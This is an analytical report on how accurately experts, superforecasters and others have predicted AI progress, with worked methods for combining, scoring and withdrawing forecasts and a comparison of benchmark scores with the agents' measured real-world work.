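Mass surveys take little of each respondent's time and don't pay for accuracy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a more demanding method. Members of its panel, LEAP, receive new questions every month. They include 339 experts (computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers), members of the public, and superforecasters, most of whom finished in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament funded by US intelligence. The median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster 90. Fewer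 than one in ten of the experts on the recruitment lists took part, so Murphy and colleagues reweight the answers to match the lists.

LEAP ties pay to accuracy through a scoring rule that rewards honesty. Under the Brier score, the penalty on a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If she says 90% instead, she expects 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81, or 0.25.

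In a prediction market, people trade a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens, so a price of 30 cents can be read as a probability of 30%. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can profit by correcting it. This correction requires enough traders, and many AI questions attract few. Metaculus, a forecasting website, instead combines the probabilities its users submit, and sometimes offers prizes. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that markets and Metaculus cover only a small sample of general-interest questions, and that a technicality in the rules often decides the result. A hired team of superforecasters will answer any question, but he says this costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks.

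AI systems are becoming a cheaper alternative to human forecasters. Alexander reports that specialised ones now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. In the contest described in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters scored 0.26 points per question higher than a team of the ten best bots, a gap that chance could easily produce. But four of the professionals beat every individual bot. Alexander says it remains to be tested how well the bots do on less ordinary questions.

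The last source is free and consists of predictions that named individuals make in essays and interviews. Nobody pools these predictions, and the public tends to hear about the boldest ones.

### The forecasts about mathematics

The largest recorded forecasting error concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked over 1,000 researchers when AI would solve an unsolved problem of that rank. Their median answer was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

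The forecast in the 2023 survey was 27 years, or about 2050, so a year of rapid progress in AI had not brought the predicted date any closer. The survey counted a task as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. By that definition, AI reached the milestone before the proof appeared.

Other groups came closer. The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30%, and another quarter gave more than 81%. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

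By December 2024, 225 people had answered Metaculus' question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, and together they gave a probability of 40%. The question has no deadline, so this forecast isn't necessarily bolder than the researchers' forecast of 2054. Someone who expected the next solution in 2050 could still have given AI a 40% chance of finding it.

One early solution cannot show that a median of 2054 was unreasonable, because a median leaves a 50% chance of an earlier date. Scoring the researchers properly would require the probability they gave to 2026. Forecasts of other mathematical and programming results were also too low, which strengthens the case against them. In August 2025 Todd predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026, which was above what most of the panel expected. Models reached about 40% by the end of 2025 and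 94% by September 2026. The median expert had expected 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public 50%. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, Todd predicted 23% for the end of 2026, again well above the average forecast, but models already had 53% at the end of 2025.

### Forecasts from 2022 and 2025

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is the best test over several years. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts, who answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first 38 to come due. Participants had given these probabilities to the AI results that actually happened:

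| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the superforecasters' larger errors on AI did not reflect poor forecasting in general. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Even then, there was only weak evidence that the crowd beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which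 suit such rules.

A survey by the AI Digest, a publication that explains AI developments, tested forecasts one year ahead. Its 421 participants came mainly through social media and a newsletter. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

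| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts are much better than the ones from 2022. On SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, they are very close to the trend extrapolations of Pimpale and colleagues (87% and 66%), which did slightly better on both. Some participants made their Cybench forecasts worse by guessing that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking benchmark, a consideration that trend extrapolation could not have included.

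Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On the benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained the result, but on the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, only 58% did. The median forecast for that revenue, as an annual rate at the end of 2025, was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

LEAP's forecasts in spring 2026 became outdated even faster. Between 20 April and 11 May, panelists predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the medians as 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6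 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year.

Experts can also be wrong about the present. In a Forecasting Research Institute study of biological risk, published in July 2025, experts predicted that AI models would gain an ability in virology at a future date, when existing models already had it. The AI Digest's participants seem to have made a similar mistake. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI's rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk would rise from medium to high during 2025, and it did rise. According to Epoch AI, many had considered whether a model could invent a new threat but overlooked how much it could help a beginner with a known one.

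### What forecasters did not underestimate

Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. The AI Digest's participants overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found the same pattern in an earlier contest with cash prizes. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power, the number of publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

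Forecasters can also overestimate technological progress. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Revenue is the main economic measure on which AI moved faster than forecasters expected. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but according to Todd's figures they were at $100 billion by July. His own forecast of $225 billion for all the leading companies may turn out too high.

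The correct forecasts about GDP are weaker evidence of skill than they look. Someone who knows nothing about AI and always expects next year to resemble this one will be right about GDP and wrong about FrontierMath. Forecasts that predicted both the high scores and the small economic effects would show understanding. Todd came fairly close in an essay of March 2025. His figures for capabilities were mostly too low, but he argued that the main sources of progress would keep working through 2028 and that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while.

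### How accurate AI 2027 has been

The scenario *AI 2027* contains many dated predictions, which makes it easier to grade than most essays. Two of its writers graded it in February 2026 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). For each measurable prediction, they estimated the pace of events relative to the scenario, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. Their overall figure was 65%. At that pace, a change that the scenario places a year after its start would take about 18 months. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

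In July they raised the estimate to about 75% after more data came in, and by October Todd was citing a range of 70% to 90%. By then, some measures were ahead of the scenario. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

The grade depends on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them by category gave 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace, while counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who were grading their own work, prefer the lower figures. A pace below 100% was to be expected because, as Todd points out, the scenario described the course of events its writers thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast.

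The scenario places the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence in 2027. If the pace stayed at 65%, that rise would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo give this only as a starting point, because growth in computing power and staff may slow and AI may speed up the research. Still, at a pace of 75%, events would fall about four months behind for every year of the scenario, which is a small error compared with those of most surveys.

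### Does Todd's ranking hold up?

In October 2026 Todd ranked the groups by how accurate their forecasts had been over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but also predicted slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that anyone who expected the leaders' predictions for the next six months to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

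The leaders look much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which collects the loudest public predictions about AI. Of the five predictions settled by early September, only one had come true, a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the four failures came from heads of AI companies: Sam Altman on agents joining the workforce in 2025, Dario Amodei on AI writing 90% of code, and Elon Musk on AI becoming smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Loud predictions are probably more extreme than a leader's average one. The ledger also counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a failure, while Todd would count it as slightly too optimistic.

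Reviews of earlier forecasts have been equally contradictory. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked at 32 milestones from AI Impacts' 2016 survey of researchers and judged their forecasts "just right". The blog Planned Obsolescence concluded that progress in language models had surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023.

A more serious problem is that nearly all of Todd's questions depend on the same event, the unusually fast progress of AI in 2026. Because of it, whoever gave the highest numbers did best on almost every question, so twenty correct answers may be little better evidence than one. But in the AI Digest's survey, which covers 2025, participants who expected machines to match people at everything by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than the rest and scored no better. Cotra, who was too bullish about 2025 and too cautious about 2026, came third out of 421.

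Another weakness of Todd's rule for translating leaders' dates is that he found it after seeing the results. It is also imprecise, since 18 months is three times as long as six. It would be worth applying the rule to the leaders' current predictions and checking the results in 2028.

The finding that superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did is the best supported, because the 2022 tournament recorded the forecasts years in advance and someone else scored them. But that order may not last. In spring 2026 the median superforecaster expected models to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2028, and the median expert by 2030.

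### Why the forecasts were too low

Todd blames his early errors partly on the change of trend in 2024. At the start of 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress would last, so he often predicted a rate halfway between the old and new ones. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the old trend was 6 points a year and the new one was 14, so a forecaster who did this would expect 10 points a year and be 8 points too low after two years.

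LEAP's time-horizon forecasts look as if the panel went back to the old trend entirely. If a horizon of 1.5 hours on 20 April doubles every seven months, the rate METR originally measured, it reaches 3.4 hours at the end of December, which is the experts' median forecast. With a doubling time of four months it would reach 6.4 hours, and Todd, who by then trusted the faster trend, predicted 6. The match does not prove that panelists calculated their forecasts this way.

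Todd's second mistake was to measure progress in percentage points rather than log-odds. This matters most for hard new benchmarks. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, adding two points a year gives 6%, 8% and 10% for the next three years, while equal steps in log-odds give 8%, 15% and 26%.

The choice of scale explains much less of the gap between forecast and result once scores are in the middle of the range. The best FrontierMath score was about 24% at the end of 2024 and 41% at the end of 2025. Repeating that gain in percentage points gives 57% for the end of 2026, and repeating it in log-odds gives 60%. Models had reached 94% by September of that year, so most of the gap came from faster progress, which neither extrapolation would have predicted.

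Some participants also started from old figures. The AI Digest told them that current annual revenue was $4.7 billion, based on a number for OpenAI from August 2024. By the end of that year, the total was about $6.4 billion. At the high end, many participants expected revenue to triple, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling even the right figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

Forecasters can also overcorrect. The AI Digest's median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30 points too low before OpenAI announced o3's results in December 2024, and about 10 points too high afterwards. Similarly, in February 2025, traders in the market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* gave a 59% chance to a score above 50%, and only 12% to the range that contained the result.

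### Two phrasings, 69 years apart

Part of the error comes from how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked one random group of researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another group when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The first group's combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2047, and the second group's by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than sixty years.

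Grace and colleagues do not know why the two questions got different answers. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, which may have made full automation seem harder. Some may have thought of physical work only when they read the word "occupation", or may have considered when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions told them not to.

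Forecasts also depend on the format of the answer. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. For the question about tasks, the 50% point was 34 years away in the first format and 17 years away in the second. That difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast since 2022. Grace and colleagues give both formats equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate.

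Even the combined answers are inconsistent. Researchers expected AI to solve a Millennium-type problem in about 2050, three years after they expected it to be able to do every task. Different people answered the two questions, so individuals may not have contradicted themselves, but no one could consistently hold both average views. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) advises against reducing the survey to a single median. He suggests reporting that researchers give a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

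LEAP has had a similar problem. Its panelists forecast what the panel itself would say in 2030 about AI progress, but its first report described the result as the average expert's probability, 23%, that "rapid" progress would happen by then.

### Designing and reading a survey

Most of these errors suggest a change to the questionnaire:

- Next to each question, print the best current score, its date and the conditions of the test. If a new model changes the score while the survey is open, separate the answers from before and after.
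- Show what the long-run trend and the recent trend each predict, and ask people who depart from both to give a reason. For scores near 0% or 100%, calculate the trends in log-odds.
- Give random halves of the group different wordings and publish both results. AI forecasters can try out dozens of wordings cheaply before any person sees the question.
- Ask for the dates by which the event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, because a median alone cannot be scored against an early surprise.
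- Include some questions that come due within a year, and pay for accuracy on them.

So far, accuracy on short-term questions has not indicated whose long-term forecasts to believe. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk.

Readers of a survey should first check whether its headline result depends on a condition. In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happened. Half of 80% is 40%, so the typical expert thought it more likely than not that this would not happen by 2050. Summarizing the result as "Experts expect AGI by 2050" is therefore misleading.

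The date of the survey matters nearly as much, because a survey taken before the latest major models came out mainly records what people thought of earlier ones. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. In 2026, the superforecasters on LEAP gave it an 80% chance before 2100, with a median date of 2047 if it happened, which implies about a 40% chance by 2047. The two surveys define AGI differently, but surely not by enough to explain the change.

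In LEAP's first three surveys, about half of the total variation in answers came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so the median leaves out much of both. A developer deciding how early to prepare safeguards should also look at the date by which the group sees a 10% chance of a capability arriving, and at what the quarter of the panel that expects the fastest progress predicts. For forecasting a benchmark score a few months ahead, the recent trend is a better starting point than a survey, which is most useful for the reasons people give for expecting a departure from that trend.

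## Combining the estimates and stating the uncertainty

A developer preparing safeguards for next year needs a single probability, but it usually has several forecasts that disagree. The arithmetic for combining them is simple, and most of the difficulty is in deciding how much weight to give each one.

### An invented forecast from start to finish

All the numbers in this example are invented. The best model scores 30% on a benchmark of hazardous skills. The developer would be concerned about a score of 75% and wants to know how likely a model is to reach it within a year on the same tasks, with the same tools and token budget.

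In log-odds, 30% is −0.85 and 75% is 1.10, so the score has to rise by 1.95. Over the benchmark's whole history, the best score has risen by 1.2 a year. The rate across the last few record-setting models is 2.4 a year, but that could be luck. The forecaster gives the slow trend a weight of 60% and the fast one 40%. She assumes the result will be normally distributed around whichever trend is right, with a standard deviation of 0.6, which is about 15 percentage points near the middle of the scale.

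The chance of crossing is the share of each distribution above a rise of 1.95. For the slow trend, that rise is (1.95 − 1.2) / 0.6 = 1.25 standard deviations above the expected one.

| | Slow trend | Fast trend |
|---|---|---|
| Expected rise in log-odds | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Central forecast of the score | 59% | 83% |
| Required rise compared with expected rise | 1.24 standard deviations above | 0.76 standard deviations below |
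| Chance of reaching 75% | 11% | 78% |

Weighting the two chances gives the combined figure:

0.6 × 0.107 + 0.4 × 0.775 = 0.374, or about 37%

The forecaster also thinks better prompts, tools and budgets would add 0.5 to the log-odds of any model's score. A measured rise of 1.45 would then be enough for the model's real ability to reach 75%. The chances become 34% under the slow trend and 94% under the fast one, or about 58% combined.

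The 37% is the chance that the standard test will show 75%, and the 58% is the chance that a skilled team could get the model to score 75%. The 58% matters more for safeguards against well-resourced attackers, but checking it requires a more thorough test. Uncertainty about the size of the gap makes little difference here. If the gap is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the estimate is still about 58%.

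The weights affect the result more than the standard deviation does. Moving the weight on the fast trend from 20% to 60% raises the chance of crossing on the standard test from 24% to 51%, while changing the standard deviation to 0.3 or 1.2 only moves it to 38% or 42%. An honest statement of the result would therefore give the chance as "about 37%, and between 24% and 51% for other reasonable weights", and include a range for the score itself, which in this example has an 80% chance of landing between 44% and 88%.

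### What is lost by averaging the trends first

One could average the two trends into one forecast. The weighted average is a rise of 1.68 a year, which gives a 33% chance of crossing with the same standard deviation of 0.6.

The average is too confident because it leaves out the disagreement between the trends. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, a review of fifty years of research, give the variance of a mixture of forecasts with weights *w*ᵢ, means *μ*ᵢ and standard deviations *σ*ᵢ:

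variance = Σ *w*ᵢ*σ*ᵢ² + Σ *w*ᵢ(*μ*ᵢ − *μ*)²

where *μ* is the weighted average of the means. In the example the first term is 0.36 and the second is 0.35, so averaging first throws away almost half of the variance.

The four-point difference grows for more extreme outcomes. If the developer were concerned about a score of 90%, the mixture would give a chance of about 6% and the averaged trend about 1%. Averaging can also give the higher figure. With the elicitation gap included, it gives 65%, compared with 58% for the mixture.

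Averaging first is better in some cases, such as when two analysts estimate the slope of the same history with different random errors, because the average is probably closer to the truth than either estimate. Wang and colleagues warn that a mixture of forecasts can be too wide even if each one is well calibrated. In the example, though, the slow and fast trends are competing accounts of whether progress has sped up, and the forecaster does not expect a rise of 1.68 under either one.

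### Choosing the weights

Epoch AI's capability index covers about three and a half years of leading models and has one clear break in the trend, in 2024. This suggests a chance of about 25% that the trend will break in any given year. But a single event is very weak evidence, so the 95% range for that chance runs from under 1% to about 80%.

A forecaster can use backtests to adjust this starting point. Suppose the recent scores in the invented example are 1.6 times as probable under the fast trend as under the slow one. By Bayes' theorem, the odds on the fast trend rise from 1:3 to 1.6:3, which raises its weight from 25% to 35%. A backtest seldom justifies a much larger change. Epoch AI checked the ranking of its eight curves by dropping observations and comparing the curves again. A curve stayed in contention if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Several upward-bending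 curves did well on each of the measures that showed a speed-up. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reaches a similar conclusion about time horizons. Giving all the weight to the best-fitting curve ignores how close the others came.

Human forecasts can add information that is not in the curves, such as news of a training method that has yet to produce a released model. Suppose a panel gives a 45% chance of reaching 75% on the standard test. The forecaster can work out which weight on the fast trend would produce that answer:

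(0.45 − 0.107) / (0.775 − 0.107) = 0.51

Most of the panelists have seen the same chart, so she counts the panel's estimate for one third and her own estimate of 35% for two thirds. This gives 40%, the weight used in the example. She can't prove that one third is right, but writing it down lets others disagree with it.

The forecasts for 2025 show how limited the panel's independence can be. Pimpale and colleagues and the survey in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* forecast three of the same benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues' curves and the survey's median were both too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench and RE-Bench, although the RE-Bench curve assumed little tuning of the agents. When two forecasts err in the same direction, their average cannot be more accurate than the better one.

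Comparing the weighted estimate with an equal-weight one is a useful check. Wang and colleagues report that simple averages often beat elaborate weighting schemes, because estimating weights from a short record introduces errors. In the M4 forecasting competition, an equal-weight combination came third on yearly data. In the example, equal weights would give 44% instead of 37%. If a developer would act differently at 44%, its decision depends on a difference that the evidence probably can't support.

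### Why four charts may be one piece of evidence

The forecaster might find four charts that each favour the fast trend by a factor of 1.6. If the charts were independent, she could multiply the factors to get 6.6, and the weight on the fast trend would rise from 25% to 69%. But if all four use scores from the same benchmark, one batch of unusually easy tasks could have skewed all of them. She should then count the factor roughly once, which raises the weight only to 35%. Standard Bayesian weights don't make this correction because they ignore correlations between the forecasts, as Wang and colleagues note.

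Shared data are the normal situation in AI forecasting. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public record for 62 selected AI systems. Of 71 quantitative results, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. Costa converts the sources' shares into an effective number of sources:

effective number = 1 / Σ (share)²

The data come from 16 sources, but the effective number is only 1.85, because METR's 73% share contributes 0.536 to the sum of squared shares and all the other sources together contribute 0.006. The 52 METR measurements therefore cannot be treated as 52 independent replications. The audit is not exhaustive, and Costa does not fault METR for producing so many measurements.

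A capability index and a time horizon can also agree misleadingly. If both added, at about the same time, tests that separate strong models more sharply, both trends would steepen even if the rate of progress had not changed. The simplest precaution is to group methods by the data they use, combine the methods within each group, and then weight the groups. For example, a straight line, an S-curve and a spline fitted to the same scores would share one group's weight.

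### Scoring the forecast

Forecasters commonly use two penalties. One is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The other is

logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

Lower scores are better under both rules. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) calls a scoring rule strictly proper if a forecaster can minimize her expected penalty only by reporting exactly what she believes. Both rules meet this definition. Counting how often a forecast was on the right side of 50% doesn't meet it, because forecasts of 51% and 99% would earn the same score.

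A forecast also needs competitors. One baseline is that the score will not change, and another is that its log-odds will continue along a straight line. In the example, the slow trend serves as the straight line. With the same standard deviation of 0.6, the Brier scores on the standard test would be:

| Forecast | Chance of reaching 75% | Penalty if a model reaches it | Penalty if none does |
|---|---|---|---|
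| No change | under 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Straight line in log-odds | 11% | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Trends averaged first | 33% | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Mixture | 37% | 0.40 | 0.14 |

If no model reaches 75%, the mixture gets the worst score of the four, but that would not show that it was a bad forecast. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) gives (*p* − *q*)² as the expected Brier penalty for reporting *q* when the true probability is *p*. If 37% is correct, the straight line's 11% incurs an average penalty of 0.07 per question. The difference between the two forecasts' Brier scores on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.25, so it takes around 55 independent questions before the mixture's average advantage is twice its standard error. Separating 37% from 33% would take more than 2,000. Developers will rarely have even 55, so they should also check the scores they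 forecast, by measuring the average error in log-odds and counting how many results fall inside the 80% ranges.

The choice of scoring rule matters most for unlikely events. Suppose the mixture gave a 6% chance that a model would reach 90%, the averaged trend gave 1%, and the model does reach it. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.89 and 0.98, but their logarithmic scores are 2.9 and 4.5. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests the Brier score for cases where overconfidence is less dangerous. The logarithmic score is therefore the better choice for hazardous skills, provided that nobody forecasts exactly 0%, since the penalty for being wrong is then infinite. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) adds that the logarithmic score favours the less certain of two equally calibrated forecasts, a bias towards caution that seems tolerable here.

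Forecasting methods do not always beat the baselines. Predicting a benchmark score from the release date with an S-curve amounts to fitting a straight line to the score's log-odds. In the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues, four of the five other methods beat this approach, but the one that used compute to predict Elo ratings, and those ratings to predict scores, did much worse.

The no-change baseline depends on its starting date. When the 2025 survey opened, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 55%, and a forecast of no change would have been 26 points too low. OpenAI's o3 then raised the best score to 72%, and a forecast of no change from there would have been only 9 points too low. The median forecast missed by 7 points, so how much better it looks than the baseline depends mostly on which starting date the scorer picks. Costa asks forecasters to freeze the backtest in advance for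 similar reasons.

### When to withdraw a forecast

A forecaster should decide before publishing what would make her take the forecast down. Four signs are worth writing into it:

- The best models are close to the benchmark's ceiling. If faulty answer keys limit even a perfect model to 90%, the invented forecast falls from 37% to about 25% with the same trends on the rescaled scores. That fall would say nothing reassuring about the hazardous skill. Time horizons fail differently, because their intervals become very wide. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.
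- The testers have replaced some of the tasks. Costa compared seven systems on METR's old and new suites and found that one doubling of the horizon on the old suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A doubling time fitted to the old suite would then be too long for the new one. With only seven systems the 95% range is 1.02 to 1.39, so the conversion is rough.
- Developers have adopted a new training method, as they did with reasoning training in 2024.
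- The forecast's interval excludes the newest model, even after allowing for error in that model's score.

The last sign would have worked fairly quickly in 2024. Epoch AI's line for models without reasoning training stood at about 135 that December. OpenAI released o1 that month, and it scored 143, with a 90% interval of 141 to 144. This check uses hindsight, because the line includes some later models, but the gap is much wider than the uncertainty in o1's score.

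Even a calibrated 90% interval misses one model in ten, so a single narrow miss is a reason to check the test conditions and reweight the estimates. If the errors are independent, two misses in a row on the same side would happen by chance only about once in 200 pairs, so they justify withdrawing the forecast. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues replaced their predicted dates after a single surprise, when METR's estimate implied a speed-up from AI that they called very unexpected.

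A withdrawn forecast should stay in the record, and its author should still score it on the original date. Otherwise, forecasters could improve their averages by withdrawing forecasts that were about to fail.

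## What a predicted score says about real work

A forecaster can predict a benchmark score exactly and still give a company the wrong idea of what the model will do for it. When METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it warned that the best agents could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as a remote executive assistant's, and that it was unclear how their rising abilities related to real-world effects. By late 2026, better evidence showed errors in both directions. Agents inside AI companies finished much less of their work than their test results suggested, while models did more in mathematics than almost anyone had expected from their test results.

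### How tests differ from jobs

A task on SWE-bench Verified gives the model a code base and a description of a fault. A program then runs tests that pass only if the fault is gone. An engineer at a company might hear only that customers find the export function slow. She then has to do work that no program can fully check in a few seconds: find out which customers, decide whether this matters more than her other work, ask the colleague who knows why the code is the way it is, and judge whether her fix will cause trouble next year.

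People who build benchmarks prefer tasks that can be scored automatically because they have to score hundreds of attempts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam describes the result as a selection bias towards clear-cut tasks and away from the messiness of real work. Reinforcement learning also needs automatic scores, so developers train models on much the same kind of task that benchmarks contain.

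A company can even train for a benchmark without meaning to. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had published a short description of every task in HCAST, the collection that supplied most of METR's longer tasks. Only six of the tasks on METR's chart were in the two-to-four-hour range, and most of those were cybersecurity contests. A company that trained its model on such contests for another reason would also have lengthened the model's horizon.

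In a July note, METR (2026) observed that most tests of AI research give no human score for comparison, or only the score that people reach after 8 or 40 hours, and that the problems often don't resemble research at the leading companies. A model that does better on a training problem than one person does in a working day may still be unable to improve a method that hundreds of specialists have refined for years.

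### What agents finish inside OpenAI

The most detailed public data on real work come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which appeared on 18 November and covers the agents that the company's own researchers use. OpenAI estimated how long each delegated task would have taken a person, and whether the agent finished it without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these results:

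| Estimated human time | Finished without help, March | Finished without help, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of work affected agents' success more than seven months of progress did. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded on 79% of the tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users.

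Such differences make the rise since March hard to interpret, because researchers may have changed what they delegate. Stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both have raised the success rate (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). Suppose researchers delegated only the two kinds of work just mentioned. If monitoring went from 20% of the tasks to 60%, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% with no change in the agents. In September The Rundown AI reported that people at OpenAI were using agents more for monitoring and troubleshooting, so a change in the mix of tasks probably caused part of the rise.

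The meaning of a score also depends on how success is defined. According to Fortune (2026), an earlier OpenAI report showed that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The success charts in that report also left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If 100 tasks end in 40 successes, 30 failures and 30 unclear results, leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. OpenAI used a different method in November. Anthropic instead reports the share of its AI research and development that Claude led, which was 26% in August. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the figure.

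METR's curve converts OpenAI's rates into rough time horizons if each group of tasks is placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones. The October rates give a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The March rates give 51 minutes and 13 minutes.

On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled every five months, close to the pace on METR's own tasks, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. The success rate rose more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones (by 1.28 in log-odds, compared with 1.05), which flattened the curve. On a flatter curve, tasks have to be much shorter before the success rate reaches 80%. The 80% figures are less certain because they extend the curve far below the shortest tasks in the table.

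### A factor of 33

For his critique, Naam converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR 80% time horizons and compared the results with the success rates that OpenAI and Google report from inside their companies. For the same models, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as the one observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one observed at Google. For the best model on the trend at 1 September, the converted horizon was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the observed horizon at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one at Google (about 9 minutes). Naam adds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict, so the gap is widening.

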